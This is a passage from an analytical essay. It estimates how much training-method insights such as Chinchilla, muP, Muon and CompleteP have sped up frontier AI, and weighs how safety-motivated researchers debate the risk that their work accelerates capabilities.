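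The value of the Chinchilla rule also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of 3.7 at 1.3×10²² FLOP but about 14 at the compute used for Gopher. They used the constants that DeepMind originally published. With the corrected constants, the gain at Gopher's scale is about 6. The correction therefore changes the estimate by a factor of more than two, which is larger than the gain from most insights.

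The 3,360-fold total is even less certain. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights and took roughly 2×10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the extrapolation covers a factor of about 60,000 in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also put much less effort into scaling LSTMs than transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM could narrow the gap.

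If the broad picture is right, most research on optimizers, normalization and schedules has produced small gains. The main exception is the Chinchilla rule, which came from studying how training changes with scale. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that some changes with small gains, such as RMSNorm, also make training more reliable. More reliable training means fewer failed runs, and gains measured on finished runs don't include the compute this saves.

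### Newer estimates

Estimates from late 2025 and 2026 differ on both how fast progress is and what causes it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Its estimates of efficiency growth are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the gains from newer training data and newer model recipes separately. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's and included changes to optimizers, normalization and starting weights. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Together, these multiply to 44-fold over about six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han caution against concluding that work on models hardly mattered in this period. Because they tested at one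 modest scale, they could also have missed changes that help only in larger runs.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. It warns that relaxing common assumptions can change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

Comparisons between finished models can give much larger numbers. In September 2026 the AI company Magic reported how much less compute its own recipe needed to match the loss of four open models, in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026):

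| Compared with | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29× | 24× | 72× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48× | 45× | 127× |
| Kimi K2 | 31× | 41× | 58× |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47× | 35× | 15× |

The compute savings from the same recipe range from 15-fold to 127-fold, depending on the comparison model and the test. Part of the gain may also reflect comparison models being trained past the compute optimum, which is common for open models and uses more compute than needed to reach the same loss.

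A similar problem affects *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong about how quickly later models reach an earlier model's capabilities with less compute. One commenter attributed the high figure mainly to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models look very efficient compared with those two. The estimate is useful for predicting how soon a smaller company can copy a given capability, but it is weak evidence of how fast the best methods are improving.

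### Converting a gain into days

A gain can be converted into time by asking how long the field usually takes to improve efficiency by the same factor:

days = 365 × ln(gain) / ln(yearly improvement)

For CompleteP's gain of 1.13 and a trend of 2.5-fold a year, the answer is about 50 days. Put differently, the field would need about seven gains of this size every year to keep up the trend, even if they multiplied perfectly. The answer depends on the trend:

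| Assumed trend | Improvement per year | Value of CompleteP's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 5 months | 5.3-fold | 28 days |
| 22,000-fold in eleven years | 2.5-fold | 50 days |
| 3,360-fold in eleven years | 2.1-fold | 62 days |
| 2,200-fold in eleven years | 2.0-fold | 66 days |
| Halving every 14 months | 1.8-fold | 77 days |

Each insight saves less time when progress is faster, and progress has probably sped up. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It measured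 task performance, not pre-training efficiency, but if efficiency has also been improving twice as fast, CompleteP would be worth 25 days of progress instead of 50.

A 1.13-fold gain equals 50 days of efficiency progress, but it brings a given level of effective compute forward by only 18 days, because labs also keep buying more chips. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. Together with a 2.5-fold yearly improvement in efficiency, this makes effective compute grow about 12-fold a year.

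Both figures assume that every leading developer adopts the method at once, that it works as well at frontier scale as it did with 1.9 billion weights, and that nobody else would have found it. Suppose instead that another group would have published the same method three months later. A model that arrives within those three months can still be up to 50 days early, using the simpler figure. Later models gain nothing directly, because developers would have had the method by then anyway.

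The average effect on a milestone, such as a particular dangerous capability, depends on when the milestone would otherwise arrive. If it is equally likely to come at any time in the next three years, the average is about 50 days multiplied by the share of those three years in which only the original discovery makes the method available:

| Others would have found it after | Largest possible effect | Average effect |
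|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 30 days | 1.4 days |
| 3 months | 50 days | 4 days |
| 12 months | 50 days | 17 days |
| More than three years | 50 days | 50 days |

Starting from 18 days instead of 50, the average for a three-month lead falls to about 1.5 days.

An insight can still have a lasting effect if it speeds up other research while the lead lasts. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

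research speed ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If CompleteP cut the compute needed for every experiment by 11.8 percent, a lab could run 13 percent more experiments with the same chips. With the same amount of labour, research would go about 6 percent faster. Over three months, that adds up to about five extra days of research, and the lab would keep that head start after others found the method. This estimate is probably too high, because many experiments would not use CompleteP.

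### Why a six-week delay may matter for only three days

A delay at a single lab can delay the arrival of a capability by much less time. Anthropic is delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks the true delay is slightly longer (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

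The main reason is that Anthropic's research continues, so a run that starts six weeks late can use six more weeks of improvements. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the delay makes the run about 1.11 times as efficient, nearly as large a gain as CompleteP's.

The same model gives very different results for another kind of delay, in which a company waits before using each new AI system to help with AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence.

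| Delay | Outcome postponed | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14 days, every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 days, every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14 days, every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 days, every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

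A six-week delay therefore set progress back by less than three days in one case, while a two-week delay set it back by more than five weeks in another. The effects of the waiting period accumulate because it applies to each new model and slows the research that produces the next one. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse.

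These results come from a model with wide uncertainty, and they can't be turned into an exchange rate for training insights, because a delay postpones one run, while a better method can improve every later run and experiment. Six weeks became 2 to 3 days, a ratio of about 6 percent. Applying that ratio to CompleteP's 50 days would give 3 days, but it would leave out the benefit to later work. The AI Futures model also ties milestones to effective compute (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*), so the timing of one run matters less than how quickly effective compute grows.

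Effective compute in pre-training only partly predicts what a model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a common scale of capabilities. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about using pre-training loss to limit AI development. If a dangerous capability depends mostly on reinforcement learning, more efficient pre-training may not make it arrive much sooner.

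Gains also reach finished models unevenly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the losses of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research at once, along with compute it had not been able to use well. If so, many of the insights existed long before they affected a released model.

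The value of an early discovery can therefore depend on the schedule of large runs. Suppose a lab starts one every six months and can't change its methods partway through. Finding a method two months earlier has a one in three chance of getting it into an earlier run, which brings the benefit forward by six months. Otherwise the lab uses the method in the same run as it would have anyway, and the earlier discovery makes no difference to its next model.

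## Has deep learning theory sped up frontier AI?

Deep learning theory has probably sped up frontier AI a little, mainly by producing muP and contributing to the invention of Muon. Most of the other training methods that developers have disclosed came from measurement or trial and error. Labs could also have replaced much of what theory gave them with more experiments, which limits how much time theory can have saved.

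### Where the methods came from

In this section, a method's origin is whatever led its inventors to the first working version. The origin is theory if a calculation pointed to the method before anyone had tested it, and measurement if a regular pattern in experimental results did. It is trial and error if someone tried a change, often to rescue a failing run, and kept it because it helped. A later explanation doesn't change the origin.

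| Method | Origin | How it began |
|---|---|---|
| muP | Theory | A calculation of how updates add up in wide layers |
| Muon | Theory, then trial and error | Steepest descent with a limit on the spectral norm |
| Chinchilla rule | Measurement | More than 400 training runs |
| Fitted learning-rate formulas | Measurement | The best rates at several model sizes |
| Query-key normalization | Trial and error | Diverging loss in large vision models |
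| Z-loss | Trial and error | Efforts to keep PaLM's training stable |
| QK-Clip | Trial and error | Runaway attention scores in a trial for Kimi K2 |

Muon is the hardest case to credit to either theory or experiment. Theory gave a reason to make the singular values of each update equal, but researchers used experiments to determine the order of the steps and to find that Muon needs weight decay.

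Rules for batch size also have a mixed history, in which theory came after the practical rule but showed how it changes for a different optimizer. Engineers who trained networks with SGD had a rule of thumb that if they doubled both the batch size and the learning rate and took half as many steps, training followed nearly the same path. Theorists explained the rule by treating SGD as a random process in continuous time. According to Simon and colleagues, Malladi and others extended this work in 2022 to optimizers like Adam and argued that their learning rate should grow only as the square root of the batch size. A developer who quadruples the batch size should therefore quadruple the learning rate with SGD but only double it with Adam. Apple's rules for hyperparameter transfer use the same square root.

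In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Jamie Simon described how theory usually follows measurement. Large labs have big teams that measure how each hyperparameter should change with every other one. When the results show a clear exponent, a theorist can often explain it. By then the lab can already use the exponent, so the explanation saves time only if it also covers cases the lab hasn't measured.

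### Thirty-six innovations in two open models

The table above lists methods that researchers who study training often discuss, so it may overstate theory's contribution. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues a broader sample of 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Barnett chose techniques that the developers had used, regardless of how often other researchers cited them.

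Barnett sorted the innovations by what they do, not by origin, so the last two columns below add a rough judgement of how many came from work on training dynamics. The narrow count includes only innovations whose main subject is how the weights or the loss change with training. The broad count adds methods that depend on such changes but have another main purpose.

| Category | Innovations | Narrow count | Broad count |
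|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Efficiency of each step | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training across many chips | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Training process | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 6 |

The narrow count consists of AdamW, the Chinchilla scaling laws and the scaling laws Meta fitted for Llama 3. The broad count adds RMSNorm, which keeps activations at a steady size, and annealing, which switches training to high-quality data near the end. It also adds DeepSeek's method of spreading tokens evenly among a model's experts without an extra term in the loss. Work on training dynamics therefore makes up 8 to 17 percent of the list.

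None of the six seems to come from a mathematical theory of how networks learn. AdamW comes closest, because Adam's formula shows that Adam shrinks some weights more than others, but seeing this only requires algebra.

Thirteen of the 36 innovations do exactly the same calculation as before, only faster, with less memory or across more chips. No theory of learning could have produced them. Much of the progress in training large models has been computer engineering.

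Counting every innovation equally understates the contribution of scaling research, because the Chinchilla rule saved far more compute than a change like RMSNorm. The catalogue also leaves out closed models, and it ends with a model released about two months after Muon appeared, which left little time for developers to adopt it. The absence of muP is more significant, since it had been public for about two years when Meta released Llama 3. Still, Barnett could count only what developers disclosed, and developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3.

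### What theory contributed

muP gives the best reason to think that theory has mattered. Its inventors asked what happens to a network as its width n grows without limit if each layer's learning rate is

η = η₀ × n^c

where c is an exponent that the developer chooses for each layer. Some exponents make training explode, and others leave the network almost unchanged. Simon and colleagues explain that all the remaining choices lead to one of two results. In one, the network's internal features freeze near their random starting values, and training changes only how the network combines them. In the other, the features themselves keep learning. Most tasks require a network to learn features, so the theory singles out muP's exponents from infinitely many possibilities.

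A grid search could hardly have produced that result, because it finds good settings for one network at a time. Developers also learned from the theory which quantities to hold constant when they move from a small model to a large one. In the interview with Imbue, Simon compared this to testing a small model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineer knows how stress changes with size.

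Simon also said that muP "was used a lot around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era" and is now part of how people think about scaling models. *Tensor Programs V* and OpenAI's GPT-4 report share some authors, which fits his account. But Simon works outside the leading labs, so his evidence is second-hand, and he didn't say which labs used muP or how much it helped them.

The other important contribution is the spectral view of optimizers, which led to the kind of update Muon uses and to a short derivation of muP's rules. It lets someone designing a new optimizer estimate how the learning rate should change with network width before training anything. This saves experiments even when the estimate needs correcting later.

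### What theorists expect and how sceptics reply

Simon and colleagues expect such pieces to grow into a full theory. They call it learning mechanics, because it would describe how a network moves through its possible weights much as mechanics describes how objects move through space. They give five kinds of evidence:

- Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as deep networks without nonlinear steps.
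- Networks become easier to analyse when their width or depth is infinite, which is how researchers derived muP.
- Simple laws describe some overall quantities. For example, loss falls as a power of compute, and sharpness settles near 2/η.
- Researchers can separate the effects of some hyperparameters, such as width and learning rate.
- Different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with different designs, for instance, can produce nearly identical images from the same random noise.

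This is good evidence that training follows regular patterns, but most of it has not changed how labs train models. Simon and colleagues write that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning." They say it already helps with scaling laws, hyperparameter transfer, optimizers and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. The scaling laws came from measurement, though, and nobody can yet predict their exponents from first principles in realistic settings. Simon and colleagues also list what makes a good optimizer as an unsolved question, so theory helped to produce the Muon optimizer without fully explaining why it works.

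The theory of muP also has an acknowledged gap. It describes networks of unlimited width, whereas the width of real networks is far smaller than the size of their data sets, and one of its main assumptions about updates fails soon after training begins. Transferring settings from small networks to large ones is useful in practice only if the best settings stop changing at fairly small widths. Researchers have some evidence that a few properties of the network settle quickly as width grows and largely determine the best learning rate, but this explanation is recent and partial, and labs had already adopted the method.

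A reviewer on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, thought Simon and colleagues argued more convincingly that some theory will exist than that it will be useful. The reviewer thought the field had mostly explained facts that people already knew, with the notable exception of muP, and that researchers could also have found rules like muP's by experiment or by reasoning about simple examples. Engineers had told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind did not help them with language models.

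The engineers' view seems to conflict with Simon's account of muP. Both could be right if labs adopted muP as an engineering rule and the engineers no longer think of it as theory, or if the engineers work at different labs from the ones Simon describes. Neither account gives enough detail about who used what to settle the matter.

A more sympathetic reader on LessWrong, who does research in the field, values the theory mainly as a way to find the right concepts. If researchers can describe the effect of the learning rate separately from everything else, they are probably describing training in the right terms. That would be progress in understanding and might help later research, but it doesn't make the next model cheaper. This reader, too, is unsure why some optimizers generalize better than others.

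Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that theory is too far from real language models by pointing to "local theories", which explain one part of training without explaining the whole model. muP is a good example. They also note that deep learning's practical success is recent, that far more people now work on the theory, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. These replies make a future theory more plausible, but they don't show that theory has already sped up AI much.

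### Would labs have found the same methods anyway?

Theory sped up AI only if labs would otherwise have gone without its results for a while. That depends on whether someone else found the same results independently, whether experiments could have produced a substitute, and how long that would have taken.

DeepSeek published a substitute for muP in 2024, two years after *Tensor Programs V*. It was a fitted formula for the learning rate, and Zhou and colleagues later found that such a formula gave better results than muP in their tests. The public therefore had muP about two years, at most, before it could have had a substitute. A frontier lab could have paid for the small runs needed to fit a formula much earlier, so theory probably gave it a shorter lead. Smaller developers may have gained more, since a rule from a paper spares them many of those runs. Yang, Simon and Bernstein's short derivation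 from 2023 also suggests that other theorists could have reached muP more easily, although a derivation is easier to find when the result is already known.

At least three groups had reached Muon's main idea before Jordan, starting with David Carlson and colleagues in 2015, so someone would probably have made it work before long even without him. But nine years passed between Carlson's derivation and Muon, so the theory alone was not enough. Researchers also needed a fast way to calculate the update, the right order of steps and a good test. The speed contest provided the test, and it might have led to a similar optimizer by trial and error.

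The Chinchilla rule came from measurement, but it may have affected timing more than either of these. Kaplan and colleagues' mistaken rule stood for two years, while several labs had enough compute and a strong financial reason to correct it. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule took about 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth of what it took to train Gopher. Few groups could have run experiments that large at the time. Porian and colleagues later got the correct exponent with models of less than a billion weights, but by then they knew there was an error to look for. Another lab may have found the mistake before the Chinchilla work and not published it.

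Far more people could have tested many of the other improvements. Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or to the total compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The published experiments for AdamW took about 6,000 times less compute than those for the Chinchilla rule. When so many groups can test an idea, a long lead is less likely. But the estimates leave out failed experiments, and an experiment that needs little compute can still depend on a rare idea.

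### AI systems as discoverers

AI systems now do part of this research, which could shorten the leads further. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but it also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75 percent of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

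On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that these systems help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people.

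The two statements are compatible if AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. Suppose tuning takes 20 percent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 82 percent as long, so it is only about 1.2 times as fast overall. Kavukcuoglu may also have had later work in mind, because Google released three more Gemini 4 models after Argon. But he gave no figure for the speed-up, so "major factor" is hard to compare with the finding in the October report. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests a larger effect there, although extra compute for experiments may explain much of that increase.

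*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research, describes two views of AI's growing role in that research. Some observers take it as a sign that full automation is coming and could greatly accelerate progress. Others see it as an ordinary extension of earlier software tools.

The contest that Prime Intellect reported in May 2026 is a small, direct example of AI agents improving a training method, though the agents mostly tuned settings and combined known techniques. If other agents have the same strengths, they should be especially good at using experiments in place of theory. An agent can fit a learning-rate formula for a new architecture by running hundreds of small experiments, and a lab that can do this cheaply has less need for a derivation like muP's. A human theorist who publishes such a rule today therefore probably speeds up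 AI less than they would have in 2022.

AI agents could also make published theory more useful to labs by quickly trying many versions of an idea. If such agents had existed earlier, they might have turned Carlson's 2015 update into a working optimizer long before 2024. So a theoretical paper with no obvious application could speed up capabilities sooner than its authors expect.

Simon and colleagues considered whether theorists should stop because AI will understand itself before people do. They think that AI is unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly and on its own, and that human experts will keep working with it during a transition. They also argue that people who want to oversee AI will need a theory they can follow themselves. The reviewer on the Alignment Forum found this the weakest of their replies, largely because it assumes that current theory is useful. The point about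 oversight doesn't depend on that assumption, because it would apply even to a theory that AI systems discovered.

AI agents with plenty of ideas still need chips to test them. Barnett found that the compute used to develop new training methods, excluding those that needed almost none, was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical method of this kind will take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop by 2028, nearly ten times as much as the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule. Plentiful ideas from AI would then help the labs with the most compute most, and calculations that rule out bad experiments in advance would become more valuable to those labs.

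## How do safety-motivated researchers weigh the risk?

Many researchers who study training for the sake of safety accept that their results may also help labs build stronger models, but they disagree about how much this should influence what they work on. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, takes a strict position. It argues that anyone who sees more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) should regard faster public progress towards AGI as obviously bad.

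Paul Christiano appears to have written several replies to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* on LessWrong. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He too wanted to slow the development of unsafe AI, but he thought side effects on capabilities should rarely decide which safety projects people pursue. He asked Conjecture for numbers and offered a rough model of his own.

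### The A × B × C estimate

The model compares the harm from acceleration with the good that safety research does:

harm / benefit = A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Christiano put it at 1 to 10 percent. B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, as a fraction of how much they would by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10 percent. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month, and he used 10.

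C is well above 1 because a month of acceleration takes away a month of every kind of preparation, such as new laws or better security. If safety research makes up a tenth of all useful preparation, losing a month of all preparation does ten times as much harm as gaining a month of safety research does good. Christiano expected C to rise as the world responded to AI, and thought it had been much lower when few people were preparing.

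A matters because safety is a small field, so each researcher contributes a large share of its progress. Suppose 100 of 10,000 AI researchers work on safety. Each of them contributes 1 percent of safety progress and, if B is 10 percent, about 0.001 percent of capabilities progress. If C is 10, that capabilities progress does as much harm as losing 0.01 percent of safety progress, which is 1 percent of the researcher's benefit to safety.

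Christiano believed many others in the safety community would put B at about 1, or even at 10 for good alignment work. The table shows harm as a share of benefit when C is 10.

| | A = 1% | A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| B = 1 | 10% | 100% |
| B = 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

He thought a B of 1 was high enough to be worth thinking about, and a B of 10 would be a major consideration in choosing projects. This understates the concern if the safety field is larger. If a tenth of all AI researchers work on safety and B is 1, the acceleration cancels the whole benefit.

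His personal estimate of the harm was lower, at about 1 percent of the benefit. In the basic model, only capabilities research brings advanced AI closer, but he thought it accounted for less than 30 percent of the progress, with the rest coming from sources such as cheaper compute, experience with products and a growing number of trained people. He also guessed that giving up 30 percent of possible safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as shrinking all safety work by 30 percent, partly because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics.

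### How large is B for research on training?

*AI acceleration from a safety perspective* gives more efficient training techniques as an example of what alignment researchers might develop by accident. People who study training are more likely than most to do this, because their results are about the process that labs pay for.

However, a single value of B for the whole field would hide large differences. A safety researcher who improves an optimizer is doing capabilities research, so B is about 1 whatever the motive. Research on grokking and phase transitions has so far had no documented effect on the training of large models, so its B has been close to zero.

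The benefit also varies. The model assumes that safety research produces an ordinary amount of safety progress, but much of the safety field doubts that a theory of training will. If such work is only a fifth as useful as average safety research, the harm is five times as large relative to the benefit. The range then becomes 5 to 50 percent, even with B at 0.1. Christiano suspected that such doubts lay behind most objections to dual-use work. He argued that critics with these doubts should say that the work doesn't help, because that would be the main problem even if the work didn't speed up capabilities.

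The model also applies to a single finding. Under the assumptions used earlier, a gain like CompleteP's that others would have found three months later brings a milestone forward by 1.5 to 4 days on average. With C at 10, the researchers who found it would have to advance the whole safety field by 15 to 40 days to break even, and hardly any paper advances it that much.

But hardly any paper contains a gain like CompleteP's either. About seven such gains a year would account for all of the trend in efficiency. If 7,000 people work on training methods, each has on average a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one each year. A safety researcher with the same chance would, in expectation, set safety back by 0.015 to 0.04 days each year. In a safety field of 500 people, the average researcher contributes about 0.7 days of progress a year, so the expected harm is roughly 2 to 5 percent of the benefit.

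The balance is much worse for someone who is unusually good at finding such methods. If they have a 1 in 50 chance of finding one each year, the expected harm rises to between 0.3 and 0.8 days, about as much as an average safety researcher contributes. The numbers of researchers are illustrative, and the calculation overstates the value of safety work because it ignores the chance that someone else would soon have made the same safety discovery. Still, B seems to depend more on the person and the question than on the field.

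Hobbhahn is more optimistic about the field as a whole. He thinks it has a defender's advantage, meaning it helps alignment more than capabilities. He points out that machine learning rewards higher scores more than explanations, so people's ability to build models is growing faster than their understanding of them. This is a good reason to want more understanding, but it doesn't show that labs won't use the results. One reason he gives against joining the field is that many people in universities and companies already work on such questions.

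Timaeus, a research organization that applies singular learning theory to alignment, warned when it announced its launch in 2023 that fundamental progress could speed up capabilities in the medium term. It promised to set up "institutional forms" for handling this risk by the end of the project then under way, but did not describe them in the announcement. Timaeus also worried that bringing more scientists into alignment could do the same, but argued that scientists were becoming interested anyway, so outreach would mainly affect when they started and what they worked on.

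Its researchers have since published their work openly, including the 2024 experiment that divided a small model's training into stages. They may have reviewed the risks privately beforehand, so readers can learn little from the publications about what happened to the promised arrangements.

### Does a small early gain grow?

Conjecture argued that even small accelerations matter. It drew an exponential curve of AI progress on which a slight early rise made lethal AI arrive much sooner. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that the rise on the graph was large, equivalent to a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe.

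Shah also argued that compounding makes no difference if capabilities grow exponentially. Suppose they double every year. A discovery that raises them by 10 percent lets them reach every later level about 50 days (log₂(1.1) years) sooner, whether it comes now or in ten years. The absolute gain in capabilities grows each year, but the time saved stays the same.

Conjecture answered with an example in which a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20 percent a year to more than $12 billion after ten years. But if all other investment grows at the same rate, the extra money remains the same share of the total and saves no more time than it did at the start.

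Conjecture would be right if growth itself sped up as capabilities rose, which could happen as AI does more of the research. Another commenter suggested hyperbolic growth as a model of this. In a simple version, capabilities x grow according to

dx/dt = kx²

The time left before x becomes infinite is 1/(kx), so a 10 percent gain in x shortens it by about 9 percent. That is 11 months if ten years remain but only 33 days if one year remains, so an early discovery matters far more than a late one. A commenter from the research group AI Impacts described preliminary data on several technologies in which a large advance did not seem to change the later percentage rate of progress. This favours Shah's view, but most of those technologies were already following exponential trends.

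Faster progress now can also slow progress later by reducing the overhang, which is the gap between what existing AI systems could do and what people have managed to do with them. Closing the gap early leaves fewer easy improvements for later. Christiano found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring dangerous systems forward by only half a year, because building chips and training researchers also take time. People would then lose a year of preparation now but gain half a year in the period just before the danger. If a year of preparation in that period is worth two years now, the gain and the loss cancel out. He nevertheless thought in 2023 that faster progress was probably harmful on balance.

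Conjecture saw no clear difference between closing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture believed that a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for years before it spread, and that this delay drastically slowed progress. Christiano doubted that the delay mattered, because the technique became popular around the time models became good enough to benefit from it.

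### Arguments for more caution

Besides its argument from the exponential curve, Conjecture argued that capabilities research brings money, prestige and publications, so people will find plausible reasons to do it whether or not the reasons are sound. Any group can also advance capabilities without the others' consent, which makes it likely that too many will. Conjecture therefore wanted an overwhelming case for advancing capabilities, and compared that standard with the evidence people would demand before accepting that someone had to steal.

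Shah did not see these incentives in his own work at DeepMind or at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He thought many alignment researchers felt social pressure to avoid capabilities work. Research on training probably fits Conjecture's description better than most safety work, since a faster optimizer can bring citations, job offers and first place in a public speed contest.

Conjecture also warned that small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher excused their own. The A × B × C model already accounts for this, because it compares the harm and the good done by the whole safety field.

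Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disputes the model's assumption that enough extra safety research can always make up for lost time. In his example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work, of which 900 can be divided among many people. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to solve them. Research that brings AGI two years closer would leave too little time, even if it completed all 900 person-years of the divisible work. The model therefore can't describe this trade with any fixed value of C.

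Soares supported his view with cases from mathematics and physics, such as general relativity, where finding the right concepts took someone years. These cases show that some problems could not be hurried, but they don't show that alignment is one of them. Christiano disagreed that alignment progress is serial in this way and thought Soares had not really argued for it.

Soares thinks that observing current models is mostly work that many people can do in parallel, while developing new concepts mostly has to be done in sequence. If he is right, a theory of which solutions a network will learn could be worth some risk of speeding up capabilities, but a large comparison of optimizers would not be. He adds that unusual research is less likely to speed up AI but could speed it up by more if it does, because nobody else is about to make the same discovery.

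Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wants researchers to minimize capabilities externalities, the side effects of their work that advance AI capabilities. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page from his textbook, advises them to watch for these effects and to speed up safety relative to capabilities. Hendrycks counts only improvements in general abilities, such as prediction, reasoning and efficiency, as capabilities gains. Making an image classifier harder to fool may make a product more valuable, but he does not count it because it tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. He also warns against worrying about every indirect effect, since even public discussion of AI's dangers can attract investment. Better optimizers and rules for hyperparameter transfer are clearly capabilities gains by his definition, because they make training more efficient.

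Christiano thought minimizing externalities was the wrong goal. He would rather have ten units of safety progress and one of capabilities progress than one unit of safety progress alone, where a unit is the result of a fixed amount of research labour. He is right if a unit of capabilities progress does less than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety progress does good. In his model, the ratio of that harm to that good is A × C, which is between 0.1 and 1.

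### When acceleration is deliberate

Conjecture said in the discussion that it was mainly worried about people who advance capabilities on purpose and justify this as helpful for alignment. Christiano agreed that such decisions matter far more than acceleration that happens as a side effect, although he thought Conjecture had overstated the case against them.

The early work on scaling language models belongs largely in this category. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) had ten authors. Four of them, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, also worked on GPT-3 and later helped found Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused company. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, thinks that nearly all the acceleration plausibly caused by people concerned with safety came from efforts like GPT-3. In his view, the rest of the field kept favoring clever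 ideas over spending more on larger models, and OpenAI corrected this sooner than others would have. The people at OpenAI who made this change expected it to advance capabilities a lot.

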